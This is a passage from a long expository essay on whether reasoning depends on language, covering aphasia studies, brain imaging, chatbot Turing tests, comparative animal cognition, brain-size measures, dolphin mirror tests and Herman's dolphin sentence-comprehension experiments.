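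In *The Language of Thought is not Language*, Kean, Fung and colleagues gave reasoning problems to two people with global aphasia, which severely impairs both speaking and understanding. G.S., aged 50, had worked in cybersecurity, and S.A., aged 78, had been a police sergeant. They saw a list of numbers and a changed version of it, such as 1 4 7 and 7 4 1, and had to work out the rule and apply it to new lists. G.S. did better than a comparison group of 40 people whose average age was 55, and S.A. did about as well as the group. On a pattern-completion test from one of David Wechsler's intelligence scales, they scored 26 and 25 out of 30, well above the general population's average. They used numbers, symbols and gestures to explain the rules they had found.

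This S.A. is probably one of the three men in the arithmetic study, because the initials, age and illness all match and Rosemary Varley worked on both studies. So some of the best evidence comes from the same few people. That would be a serious weakness in a drug trial, but it matters less here, because one person who clearly reasons well without language is enough to refute the claim that reasoning requires language.

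Fedorenko and colleagues list many other cases, including a man who could still do algebra. Another patient, with severely impaired grammar, did as well as healthy people at working out what someone falsely believes, and even what one person thinks another believes. This poses a difficulty for Davidson's view that the concept of belief requires language, although the patient had learned a language before losing it.

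A high proportion of people with aphasia have substantial trouble with numbers, according to *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia*. Earlier case series consistently linked global aphasia with the worst number problems, as *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* reports. In MIT News' *What is language for?*, Fedorenko said that severely affected patients can do "all the things that they could do before their injury", apart from putting their thoughts into words, which is too strong as a general statement about aphasia. *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* describes 14 people with a degenerative disease that attacks grammar and speech. They did worse than healthy people at following a character's false belief in wordless videos, and those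 who had more trouble repeating complex sentences tended to do worse.

Fedorenko and colleagues offer one explanation for these failures. The brain's language areas lie close to areas that support other kinds of thinking, so a large stroke will often damage both. If this is right, a patient who has lost language but can still do arithmetic is evidence that arithmetic doesn't depend on language, even if a hundred others have lost both.

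*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* explains the famous cases differently, arguing that the patients had not lost enough language. Patients whose main problem is grammar still know many words and may still talk to themselves silently. A better test would be patients who can't produce meaningful language or match simple words to pictures, and such patients reason poorly. The published scores support part of this objection. Varley's three men each matched at least 60 of 66 spoken words to the right pictures, and G.S. could name 19 of 20 pictures of common things. S.A. could name only 1 of 20 in the later study, but he still matched 51 of 66 words to pictures. The cases therefore show that people can reason well without a working grammar, but they are weaker evidence that people can reason without words.

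### Locating the brain's language network

Researchers can also ask whether healthy people use language when they think. They use functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of which parts of the brain are active. In the standard procedure, volunteers silently read sentences and then lists of pronounceable nonsense words, such as "blunker". Both tasks involve reading, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar, so areas that respond more to the sentences probably process meaning and grammar.

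The exact position of these areas varies between people, so researchers locate them separately in each volunteer. Kean and colleagues began with five regions where earlier volunteers had shown language activity. Within each region, they selected the tenth of each volunteer's tissue that responded most strongly to sentences. They then measured how that tissue responded while that person did something else.

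Fedorenko and colleagues call these areas, which lie mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, the language network. They respond to speech, writing and sign language, both when people understand sentences and when they produce them. The network is therefore separate from the areas that handle the sounds of speech or the movements of the mouth. It is largely inactive when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, hold things in working memory, read computer code or think about what someone else believes. Other networks respond to these tasks. The multiple demand network is active during many kinds of difficult problem, and another network is active when people think about other minds.

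Kean and colleagues found this pattern with their number lists. While volunteers were still searching for the rule, the language areas hardly responded, and the multiple demand network responded strongly. For logic, they compared easier inferences with harder ones of the form "if A is B, then A is also C; A is not C; therefore A is not B." The harder inferences did not significantly increase the response in the language areas but strongly increased it in two areas of the left frontal lobe. This comparison would miss any use of language that the harder and easier problems require equally.

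Scans can also show activity in an area that may not be necessary for the task. When healthy people judge pictures of events, their language network responds, though less than it does to sentences about the same events. Yet Fedorenko and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people with severe aphasia judged such pictures as well as healthy people did. The case for separating language from thought therefore needs scans to show which areas a healthy brain uses, and studies of patients to show which of those areas it can do without.

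### Disputes over the network and over what language does

Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain has a separate language network. In *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) find it implausible that such a network, if cut out and kept alive in a vat, would understand text fed to it. They argue that averaging over many words, moments and patches of tissue hides language activity elsewhere in the brain, and that silent reading in a scanner is very unlike ordinary conversation, which involves faces, gestures and other people. They propose that a few well-connected hubs coordinate a changing set of regions across the whole brain.

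Critics also call the method circular, because researchers define the language network by its response to language and then report that it responds to language. Fedorenko and two colleagues published a reply in the same journal. Their group already guards against one form of circularity by using half of the scans to select the areas and the other half to measure them. The more important findings are about other tasks, and selecting areas by their response to language doesn't determine those results. Tissue that responds more to sentences than to nonsense could also respond strongly to arithmetic, but it doesn't.

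The objection that language extends beyond the core network is harder to answer. If other brain regions contribute to language, a person doing arithmetic could still be using some language even when the core network shows little activity. Studies of patients with aphasia don't fully rule this out, because the patients still have those other regions. But they had lost the ability to understand and build sentences, which a conversation in words requires. They are therefore counterexamples to the idea that anyone who reasons well can also converse, wherever in the brain language turns out to be.

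Another objection is about the purpose of language. In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull compares language to art, which he thinks has no purpose. He accepts that language can be a powerful instrument of communication, but argues that it creates thoughts rather than expressing them, and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. He offers this as a conjecture, drawing on the philosophy of beauty and Chomsky's theory of grammar. If he means that some thoughts exist only because we have sentences, the evidence from the patients does not refute him, because no one has tested every kind of thought. If he means that reasoning in general depends on language, he has to explain how G.S. and S.A. found the rules. He might say that the hidden system that generates sentences survived their injuries, but Fedorenko and colleagues identify that system with the language network,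 so the disagreement is again about what the damaged tissue does.

### Growing up without language

The main limit of the aphasia studies is that the patients, unlike other animals, learned a language in childhood and used it for decades. Language may have built abilities that later survived without it. The British Psychological Society made this point about Varley's three men, whose results do not rule out that people need language to learn mathematics.

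Some experiments suggest that words and symbols do help minds develop. Fedorenko and colleagues describe studies in which children or non-human primates succeeded on certain tasks about relations after learning a word or symbol for an idea such as "same". Calling the bigger of two objects "daddy" and the smaller one "baby" can also help a child succeed by drawing attention to size. An animal may therefore reason less well than it could because it lacks symbols.

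The closest human comparison is with deaf children whose hearing parents do not know a sign language. Some of these children grow up with little or no language, sometimes for years. Fedorenko and colleagues report that this harms many aspects of their thinking, but that people with this history can still learn mathematics, reason about relations, work out chains of causes and acquire rich knowledge of the world.

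Evidence from deaf people who grew up without language is the most relevant to the question about animals, but it is more limited than the evidence from aphasia. Fedorenko and colleagues support their list of abilities by citing two works by the linguist Ray Jackendoff rather than a set of experiments. They also mention Genie, an abused child who grew up without language, but call that evidence more controversial. Some abilities do develop late. A 2020 study by Richardson and colleagues found that the brain areas for thinking about other minds respond less selectively in deaf children who began learning sign language late. "Can still learn" may also describe what people achieved after acquiring some language or schooling, which would not show what they could do without language. And a deaf child without language still lives among people who point, gesture and demonstrate things.

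Babies show that some thought comes before words. Varley and colleagues note that infants and non-human primates seem able to perceive how many things are in front of them, for both small and large quantities. Fedorenko and colleagues credit babies who cannot yet talk with impressive inferences and problem-solving. These abilities are much simpler than those needed for the bracket problems that Varley's patients solved. Little is known about what happens in the brain between the ages of six months and three years, when children begin to talk, because children of that age are hard to scan.

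Exact arithmetic shows how thought might develop alongside language and later work without it. Some researchers have argued that certain Amazonian peoples have limited numerical abilities because their languages lack number words. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that words help us to compress nine objects into "nine", but point out that the numeral 9 does this too, and that mathematics with numerals does not activate the brain's language areas. People may need to learn symbols from others but then be able to use them without language.

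Fedorenko and colleagues doubt that humans could have succeeded as they have without language, because it lets each generation add to what earlier ones learned. A species without language could therefore have clever members and still build up little knowledge.

### Machines that converse

Machines now present the opposite case, since they converse fluently but people dispute whether they are intelligent. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to produce text from statistical patterns in enormous amounts of writing and from feedback on their answers. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had 284 people take part in a version of the test Turing proposed. In each of 1,023 games, a judge exchanged typed messages for up to five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. If judges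 could not tell a program from a person, the program would win half its games.

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when instructed to act like a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture, and 36% without that character. ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, won 23%, sometimes because the judge thought an AI would not be so rude. In a second experiment with 15-minute games, the newer GPT-5 won 59% with the same character.

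These results suggest that the test does not measure intelligence very directly. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability without the character, but its score halved. Only about 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, and most judges relied on small talk and style. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a partner seems. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), Segersven and Henttonen expected a Finnish version to be harder for ChatGPT 5.2, but their judges chose correctly 17 times and wrongly 16 times, and were undecided 3 times. Many judges wrongly took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. Segersven and Henttonen see the test as a measure of whether someone can pass as a member of a particular social world. A dolphin would fail such a test however well it reasoned.

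In October 2026, Pothos and Widdows argued that chatbots are intelligent for most practical purposes, citing their performance on many kinds of test, not only conversation. They discuss Searle's objection that a system can manipulate symbols perfectly without understanding them. The psychologist Stevan Harnad added that symbols get their meaning from contact with the world through the senses. Pothos and Widdows reply that if a chatbot can discuss houses, correct mistakes about them and apply the idea to new cases, a sceptic has to say what further observable evidence of understanding is missing. They acknowledge that some readers will still disagree. Anyone who accepts their reply also has to count the behaviour of animals that don't talk, such as octopuses, as evidence about their minds.

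People with aphasia matter more than chatbots to the argument from silence. G.S. and S.A. could not hold an ordinary spoken conversation, yet they reasoned better than most people, so an inability to converse does not by itself show a lack of intelligence. If chatbots are not intelligent, conversation can occur without intelligence. A dolphin that conversed would still be impressive, though, because no animal has learned to talk from billions of pages of human writing.

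A defender of the argument can reply that it is about species, and that G.S. and S.A. belong to one that talks. This is a good reply. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language, so humans do not simply inherit language from earlier speakers. But the reply changes the claim from "thinking requires language" to "an intelligent species will sooner or later produce language." Humans are the only clear example, and we cannot tell from one example whether intelligence was enough or humans also needed something else, such as the unusually close cooperation that Beecher describes.

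## Behavioural tests and brain measurements compared across species

Scientists can compare species without talking to them, by giving them the same problems or measuring their brains. The results help show whether different abilities occur together in animals, as they must for the argument from silence to work.

### How a test across species works, and how it misleads

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic. His owner, a retired teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans did badly when the questioner didn't know the answer or when blinkers hid the questioner from him. Questioners tensed slightly while Hans was tapping and relaxed when he reached the right number, so he stopped there. Von Osten did this without knowing it. Hans couldn't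 calculate, but he read human posture better than the people around him did. Researchers now usually make sure that the person testing the animal doesn't know the answer or is out of its sight.

A test across species also has to turn an ability into a choice that every species can make. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted for ravens a set of tasks that other researchers had used to compare apes with young children. In one task, the experimenter hides a peanut in one of two cups, then shakes either the full cup, which rattles, or the empty one, which doesn't, and the raven pecks at a cup. The silent version is harder because the bird has to infer from the silence that the peanut is in the other cup. Each bird got six trials of each version per round. A bird that guessed would get all six trials of one version right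 about once in 64 rounds, and at least five right about once in nine. One animal's score on one task is therefore weak evidence, and researchers have to pool many tasks or many animals.

An animal's senses, body and motives can all distort the comparison. Apes choose with their hands, but ravens have none, so Pika and colleagues let them choose by pointing or pecking with their beaks. Young ravens follow the gaze of other ravens at about eight weeks old but don't follow a human's gaze until seven weeks later, so a test with a human demonstrator makes the skill seem to develop later than it does. Ravens also live by hiding food and raiding each other's stores, yet their worst scores were for keeping track of hidden food. Pika and colleagues suggest that the birds may have seen the experimenter as a rival for the food.

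When another team gave the ape tasks to four species of parrot, the birds scored at chance on every group of tasks, although other studies have reported remarkable abilities in parrots. The two people who tested the ravens had raised them by hand, but none of the 14 who worked with the parrots had raised theirs. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had already warned that intelligence tests are "more likely endangered by the person making the experiment than by the animal".

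*Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* discusses the psychologist Euan Macphail's claim that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence. On his view, a difference in test scores may come from a difference in perception or motivation. His claim is hard to refute because nobody can rule out every such explanation, and it is hard to support for the same reason. The review recommends comparing specific abilities that researchers can define and measure, and it questions whether anyone can measure general intelligence in animals.

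Even a fair test can mislead when the sample is small. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect. In *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues examined 28 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. They estimated that a single study of animal cognition has an average power of 17%, or 9% after correcting for the tendency of striking results to get published. A study with 9% power misses a real effect about 91% of the time, and when it does find one, it exaggerates the size nearly eightfold on average. So when a study finds that two species perform alike, it may have been too small to detect a difference.

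### Self-control in 36 species, and ravens against apes

In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues published a much larger comparison, of 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes its two tasks. In the first, an animal learned that food was always in the same place, then watched the experimenter move it elsewhere. Searching in the old place was an error. In the second, the animal learned to reach around the side of an opaque cylinder to get food. The experimenters then swapped in a transparent cylinder, and an animal that reached straight for the food hit the wall and failed. The best predictor of a species' score was its absolute brain volume. Social group size was not a strong predictor, which fits poorly with the theory that social life drove the growth of large brains.

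The finding about brain volume applies mostly to monkeys and apes. According to *Self-control has a social role in primates*, they were the only group that scored significantly above chance on the first task. MacLean's team had already reported that scores rose with brain size among monkeys and apes but not among other mammals. The comparison with chance included only three bird species, so it is weak evidence about birds.

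Later work on birds contradicted the link with brain size. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these three members of the crow family match great apes at holding back a useless movement, despite their smaller brains. Holding back a movement is also an easier form of self-control than refusing a small reward now to get a larger one later. Parrots will wait longer for a better reward than most other species, so *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* asks whether the cylinder is a good test for them.

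The study by Pika and colleagues covered more abilities but far fewer animals. It tested eight hand-raised ravens on nine physical and six social tasks at the ages of 4, 8, 12 and 16 months, though one raven stopped taking part after the first round. The ravens did best at judging quantities and worst at tracking objects in space. They already performed at their full level at four months. Chimpanzees and orangutans that had taken the original tests did clearly better than the ravens in the spatial tasks, slightly better in the causal and communicative ones, and about the same in the rest.

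The similarity between ravens and apes is poor evidence that they are equal, because so few birds were tested. In many tasks the person who offered the cups also knew where the food was, so the ravens may have followed that person's unintended cues (a Clever Hans effect), though such cues can't have helped them much in the spatial tasks. It is more certain that ravens could do many of the tasks, even though their ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, their brains lack our layered cortex, and the tasks were modelled on the daily problems of apes and humans.

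### Whether animals have a general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor, called the general factor or *g*, that accounts for part of the correlation between scores on different tests. According to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024), *g* accounts for roughly half of the variation in people's scores, and the study found something similar in pigeons. Studies of other animals commonly give figures between 30% and 60%, according to *General cognitive performance declines with female age*.

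Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, found an average correlation of 0.185 across 555 pairs of abilities, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. Squaring 0.185 gives 0.034, so an animal's performance on one task typically accounts for only about 3% of the variation in performance on another. They concluded that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak.

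Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023), in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?*, dispute this reading. They argue that tests of animals are unreliable, and that unreliable tests hide real correlations. The standard correction is:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

A test with a reliability of 1 would rank the animals identically if repeated. Correcting for unreliability raises an observed correlation of 0.185 to 0.37 if both tests have a reliability of 0.5, but only to 0.23 if both have a reliability of 0.8. The objection is sound in principle, but its strength depends on how unreliable the tests are.

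Woodley of Menie and colleagues prefer to measure how much of the variation in scores a general factor explains. Their average for 12 species is about 30%, with a range from 17% in dogs to 65% in Australian magpies. Of the 1,595 animals included, 1,144 were mice.

These shares sound more impressive than a correlation of 0.185, but the two can describe the same data. Principal component analysis, one of the usual methods, finds the combination of tests that captures the most variation. If there are n tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the share it captures is:

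(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

With four tests and a correlation of 0.185, the share is 39%. With four unrelated tests it is still 25%, because the combination always captures at least one test's worth of variation. In *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2019) tested pheasants on four tasks that required learning which of two colours marked a hidden mealworm. They reported a single factor that explained 36% of the variation, although the six correlations between the tasks average only 0.13. They think the factor reflects the birds' ability to learn associations, which all four tasks required, and they don't call it general intelligence.

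The same problem undermines the reanalysis of cleaner fish. An earlier team had tested 69 of them and found no general factor. Woodley of Menie and colleagues averaged each fish's ranks across the tests and measured how strongly each test correlated with that average. They reported a factor that explained 29.9% of the variation across three tests and 19.3% across four. But each test is part of the average, so it correlates with the average automatically. Three unrelated tests would give 33% by this method and four would give 25%. Both reported figures are lower, which suggests that fish that did well on one test did, if anything, slightly worse on the others. Woodley of Menie and colleagues urge caution because their factor explains less variation than a single test does.

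Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024), in *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, found that a factor explained 47% and 52% of the variation across three learning tasks in two samples of bees. They suggest that a general factor may exist in every animal with an organised nervous system. Their samples contained only about 29 and 21 bees, and in the second the factor was almost identical to performance on the simplest task (correlation 0.997). They concede that motivation could produce the same pattern, and they call independent replication crucial.

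The evidence so far suggests that animals that are good at one task are often slightly better at others. Measurement error probably makes this relationship look weaker than it is, and differences in motivation probably make it look stronger. Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues (2025), in *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition*, add that any overall score depends on which abilities the researchers chose to test.

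Even a strong general factor within each species would not place all the species on a single scale, because correlations within a species need not hold across species. For the same reason, the link between speech and planning in people is weak evidence about sea otters.

### Whether minds in different bodies can be alike

When crows match apes on a task, biologists often call it convergent evolution, in which unrelated species independently evolve similar solutions, as birds and bats did with wings. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, argue that such convergence is limited in minds. Comparative psychologists usually treat thinking as separate from sensing and moving, so they try to remove the effects of differences in eyes or hands from their experiments. Barton and Barrett think that sensing and moving are part of thinking, so animals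 with very different bodies should have minds that differ in kind as well as in degree.

Barton and Barrett give the example of the macaque's visual cortex. Its first visual area is about half the size of a human's, but its later visual areas are only 14% of the size of ours. Those later areas also take part in working memory and in processing numbers, so it is unclear where seeing stops and thinking starts. They also point out that people ask whether crows are "feathered apes" but never whether humans are wingless crows or limbed dolphins. They think this reflects a habit of measuring every species against us.

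Their argument is a strong objection to ranking dolphins by how closely their thinking resembles ours, though a weaker one to comparing what animals achieve. A crow and an ape can both get food out of a cylinder even if they think differently, and Legg and Hutter define intelligence only by the result. But the choice of problems still favours some bodies. A dolphin would do badly on tests that involve picking things up, as a human would on a test that involves using sound to find fish buried in sand.

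### Dolphins at the mirror

An ape can show that it recognises itself in a mirror by touching a mark on its own face, but a dolphin has no hands to do this. In the early 1990s, Gordon Gallup, who invented the mark test, encouraged his student Lori Marino to try it on other kinds of animal. Marino and Diana Reiss gave two bottlenose dolphins a mirror. Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror?* reports that Marino, Reiss and Gallup called the results "suggestive" of self-recognition.

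In 2001, Reiss and Marino published a test that needed no hands. They watched whether a marked dolphin would go to a mirror and turn the marked part of its body towards it. The subjects were two males at the New York Aquarium, Presley, aged 13, and Tab, aged 17. According to a news report by Dunham, their pool had reflective glass walls, and the dolphins did not treat their reflections as they treated other dolphins.

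Scientific American's *Dolphin Self-Recognition Mirrors Our Own* describes an experiment in which researchers filmed dolphins in 30-minute sessions. They sometimes marked a dolphin with black ink, sometimes touched it with a marker full of water, and sometimes did nothing. The water left no visible trace, so this sham mark tested whether the dolphins were responding to the touch alone. Science News' *Dolphins may seek selves in mirror images* reports that the dolphins ignored sham marks at first. After receiving ink marks, they went to the mirrors to look at the marks. When they were later sham-marked again, they went to the mirrors and seemed to search for a mark that wasn't there.

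Reiss and Marino saw this search as evidence of self-aware curiosity. That is reasonable, because a dolphin that feels a touch on its side and goes to look at that side in a mirror seems to know that the side is its own. But the result also shows that a touch alone could send these dolphins to the mirror once they had experience of ink. Their visits after real marking are therefore not clear evidence that they had noticed the ink itself.

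In 2011 Gallup told Vance, in *Are Dolphins Not as Smart as We Thought?*, that the evidence was "tenuous" and that the videos were "suggestive but hardly definitive". Observers can easily agree on whether an animal touched a mark, but dolphins twist and turn constantly as they swim, so an observer has to judge whether a particular turn was an inspection. Careful scoring and control conditions reduce this problem, but with only two animals, a few errors could change the result.

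Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues (2022), in *Through the looking glass*, designed a test to avoid the dispute over what counts as inspection. They marked the skin around both of a dolphin's eyes, with visible dye on one side and transparent dye on the other. The dolphin feels both marks, so a preference for showing the visible one to the mirror can't come from touch.

Other studies of dolphins and their relatives have also had encouraging results, but with few animals. Morrison and Reiss (2018), in *Precocious development of self-awareness in dolphins*, followed two young bottlenose dolphins for three years and reported that both recognised themselves. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, gave a mirror to four belugas. Two used it to examine themselves, and one of those two passed one of a series of mark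 tests.

Dolphins can see their reflections, but they also explore their surroundings by echolocation. A mirror may therefore give a dolphin conflicting information, because it sees another dolphin but hears echoes from a flat surface. This could help it work out that the image isn't a real animal, or make the image less interesting. If dolphins had failed the mirror test, the result would have meant as little as it does for dogs, but a clear pass is good evidence whichever sense the animal prefers.

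Passing a mirror test is also evidence of something narrower than intelligence. In a book that Vance describes, the dolphin researcher Justin Gregg notes that pigeons and octopuses can learn to behave in similar ways in front of a mirror. Tests that use sound may suit dolphins better. In one, a dolphin judged which of two sounds was higher in pitch and could indicate that it was uncertain, which is evidence that dolphins can monitor their own knowledge.

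### Brain size and the encephalisation quotient

A bottlenose dolphin's brain is heavier than a human's, but so is its body, and large animals generally have large brains. The encephalisation quotient, or EQ, tries to correct for this. It is the ratio of an animal's brain mass to the mass expected for a mammal of its body size:

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)), with both masses in grams

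The power of 2/3 means that a body eight times as heavy should have a brain only four times as heavy. Surface area grows in the same way, and one idea behind the formula is that a larger body has more surface for the brain to sense and control. The constant 0.12 sets the score of a typical mammal at about 1.

For a person of 65 kg with a brain of 1,350 g, the steps are as follows.

1. The body mass is 65,000 g, and 65,000^(2/3) is about 1,617.
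2. Multiplying by 0.12 gives an expected brain mass of about 194 g.
3. Dividing 1,350 by 194 gives an EQ of about 7.

The table repeats the calculation for other animals, using round figures for the sperm whale.

| Animal | Brain mass | Body mass | Expected brain mass | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1,350 g | 65 kg | 194 g | 7.0 |
| Heavier person | 1,350 g | 85 kg | 232 g | 5.8 |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 1,600 g | 200 kg | 410 g | 3.9 |
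| Sperm whale | 8,000 g | 40,000 kg | 14,000 g | 0.6 |

The second row shows a weakness of the measure. Someone who gains 20 kg drops from 7.0 to 5.8, although their brain has not changed. Whales and dolphins carry thick blubber, which adds to their body mass without obviously needing more brain to run it, so EQ may underrate them. The score also depends on the exponent used to relate brain mass to body mass. With an exponent of 3/4, which some biologists prefer, a person's EQ would be 2.0 times a dolphin's instead of 1.8 times.

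EQ may also be the wrong measure. In MacLean's comparison, absolute brain volume predicted scores best, but EQ is designed to remove much of the effect of absolute size. Ranking species by absolute size would put a sperm whale far ahead of a person, while ranking them by EQ would put it below the average mammal. However, absolute size does not account for crows, which perform well with small brains.

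### Counting neurons

Neurons do the brain's signalling, so counting them might be better than weighing the brain. The brains of songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same size, according to Pika and colleagues, which may explain why ravens do so well. Comparisons among birds fit this idea. Pigeons learn many of the same tasks as crows but take more trials, and Sol and colleagues note that pigeons have fewer neurons in the parts of the brain that combine information.

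Neuron counts are harder to interpret in whales and dolphins. The human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has roughly 16 to 23 billion neurons, depending on the method of counting. In 2014, Mortensen and colleagues counted neurons in samples of cortex from long-finned pilot whales, which are large dolphins, and scaled up to a total of about 37 billion, more than any estimate for humans. Eriksen and Pakkenberg (2007) used a similar method on the minke whale and got about 13 billion. Roth and Dicke (2005) used the volume of the cortex and the density of its neurons to estimate only about 6 billion for bottlenose dolphins, close to their figure for chimpanzees.

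Part of this spread comes from differences in method, so comparing numbers from different studies is risky. But if the pilot whale figure is right, either pilot whales are more intelligent than people or the number of cortical neurons doesn't determine intelligence by itself. Most researchers would choose the second option, and it would then be inconsistent to cite a low count for some other species as proof that it is stupid.

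### Whether dolphins' large brains evolved to keep them warm

The neuroanatomist Paul Manger argued in 2006 that the large brains of whales and dolphins have nothing to do with intelligence and evolved in response to falling water temperatures. A brain has to stay warm to work, and water draws heat from a body much faster than air does. Manger pointed out that these animals have an unusually large number of glia, the brain's supporting cells, and sleep with one half of the brain at a time. He argued that these two features together make the brain an efficient source of heat. He also saw nothing in the brain's structure to justify claims of great intellect.

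*Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition*, the 2007 reply by Marino and colleagues, defends the link between these brains and complex thought, partly with behavioural evidence. Besides the mirror test and the experiment with uncertain pitches, it cites dolphins that follow gestural instructions, including instructions to repeat or not repeat what they have just done. It also cites dolphins that use particular body parts in new ways on request and that monitor the bubble rings they blow.

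If the experiments hold up, dolphins' behaviour is good evidence against Manger's claim that they have no special intelligence. It does little to refute his claim that their brains grew large to keep them warm, because later generations might have used the extra tissue to think. Even if large brains did not evolve for warmth, they might have evolved for hearing and analysing echoes rather than for intelligence.

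Manger's explanation also has a problem, because large-brained dolphins live in tropical seas as well as cold ones. He could reply that they inherited their brains from ancestors in colder water, but then the temperature where a species lives now would be weak evidence for or against his explanation. Vance reports that dolphin researchers widely criticised the 2006 paper. Manger later repeated his case and extended it to the behavioural studies, concluding that whales and dolphins are no more intelligent than other vertebrates. Vance describes this as the view of a small minority. Gregg takes a middle position. He considers dolphins clever but thinks people have exaggerated how far they stand out from other animals.

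More precise brain measurements would not end this dispute. To turn a brain measurement into an estimate of intelligence, researchers have to check it against behaviour in many species, and the behavioural tests have the faults already described. A measure that works for monkeys may fail for crows, and nobody can check it properly in dolphins until there are behavioural tests that suit dolphins.

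Brain measurements are even less useful for predicting conversation. Humans have the highest encephalization quotient (EQ) and are the only species that converses, but one species isn't enough to show that a high EQ explains conversation.

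## Attempts to teach animals a shared code and converse with them

To test directly whether other species can converse with people, researchers have taught animals human words, invented codes for both sides to use, and played animals' own calls back to them.

### Lilly's English lessons

The American neuroscientist John Lilly made the best-known early attempt. In *Man and Dolphin* (1961), he predicted that people would be communicating with another species within a decade or two. That year he also described his dolphins to the scientists who met at Green Bank, West Virginia, to discuss intelligent life elsewhere. At his laboratory in the US Virgin Islands, he gave dolphins fish for copying English sounds. In 1965 his colleague Margaret Howe lived for ten weeks in partly flooded rooms with a young male dolphin named Peter and gave him daily lessons in words and counting.

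Peter learned to copy the rhythm and pitch of Howe's speech, but his words were hard to make out, and nobody showed that he knew what they meant. Much of the difficulty was physical, because a dolphin makes its sounds in the air passages below its blowhole, without lips or a tongue to shape them, and Peter had to make his in air rather than under water. The lessons also rewarded imitation, so even perfect pronunciation would not have answered Descartes's objection about the magpie that says good-day for a treat. Lilly's funding ran out before the end of the decade.

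Later work suggests that English was a poor choice of sounds for dolphins, which can mimic well within their own vocal range. In *Vocal mimicry of computer-generated sounds and vocal labeling of objects* (1984), a dolphin of the same species learned to copy computer-generated whistles accurately, though it had only a few stereotyped whistles before training. According to the textbook chapter *Animal & Human Language*, it also used the new whistles as names for objects such as a ball, a hoop and a frisbee.

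### Herman's two codes

That whistling dolphin belonged to the laboratory of Louis Herman, a psychologist at the University of Hawaii. Herman soon decided that producing words was the wrong thing to test, and instead tested whether dolphins could understand instructions in an invented code. Kea, the first dolphin he taught the code, learned sounds for three objects and three actions, and then obeyed two-word combinations without further teaching. Her training ended in May 1977, when two former tank cleaners took her and another dolphin from the laboratory at night and left them in the ocean, where they almost certainly died.

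Herman began again with two young female dolphins caught in the Gulf of Mexico in 1978. Phoenix learned a code of electronic sounds played through an underwater speaker, and Akeakamai, or Ake, learned a code of a trainer's arm and hand gestures. Each code had signs for objects, actions and modifiers such as "left" and "right", and each had its own word order, as the Los Angeles Times' *Dolphins Are Getting the Word From Trainers* describes. Phoenix's code put the thing to be moved first, then the action, then the destination, while Ake's put the destination first and the action last.

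| Meaning | Phoenix's sounds | Ake's gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Take the ball to the hoop | ball, fetch, hoop | hoop, ball, fetch |
| Take the hoop to the ball | hoop, fetch, ball | ball, hoop, fetch |

Reversible pairs like these are the important test, because a dolphin that knew every sign but ignored their order would have to guess which object to carry and would be right about half the time.

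Herman's *Intelligence and rational behaviour in the bottlenosed dolphin* explains a further purpose of the order of Ake's signs. Phoenix could in principle have obeyed her signs as they arrived, by going to the ball, picking it up and then heading for the hoop. Ake couldn't, because when she had to take one object to another, the first sign named the destination. In other instructions, the first sign named the object she had to act on. "Basket, ball, in" told her to put the ball in the basket, whereas "basket, over" told her to jump over the basket. A sequence could also end in "erase", which cancelled everything before it, so she had to wait for the last sign before she knew what to do.

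Herman, Douglas Richards and James Wolz published the main results in 1984 as *Comprehension of sentences by bottlenosed dolphins*. The rules allowed hundreds of sentences of two to five words. The paper's summary, reprinted in X-Ray Mag's *Dolphins comprehend sentences*, reports that both dolphins performed far above chance on every type of sentence, in tests designed to rule out cues from the setting and bias in the observers. A dolphin could make many mistakes and still score far above chance, because if a pool holds five objects and the dolphin knows five actions, random behaviour gets a two-word command right only once in 25 tries. The Los Angeles Times reports a more informative result from the same period, when Ake got 23 of 24 sentences of two to four words right in one test.

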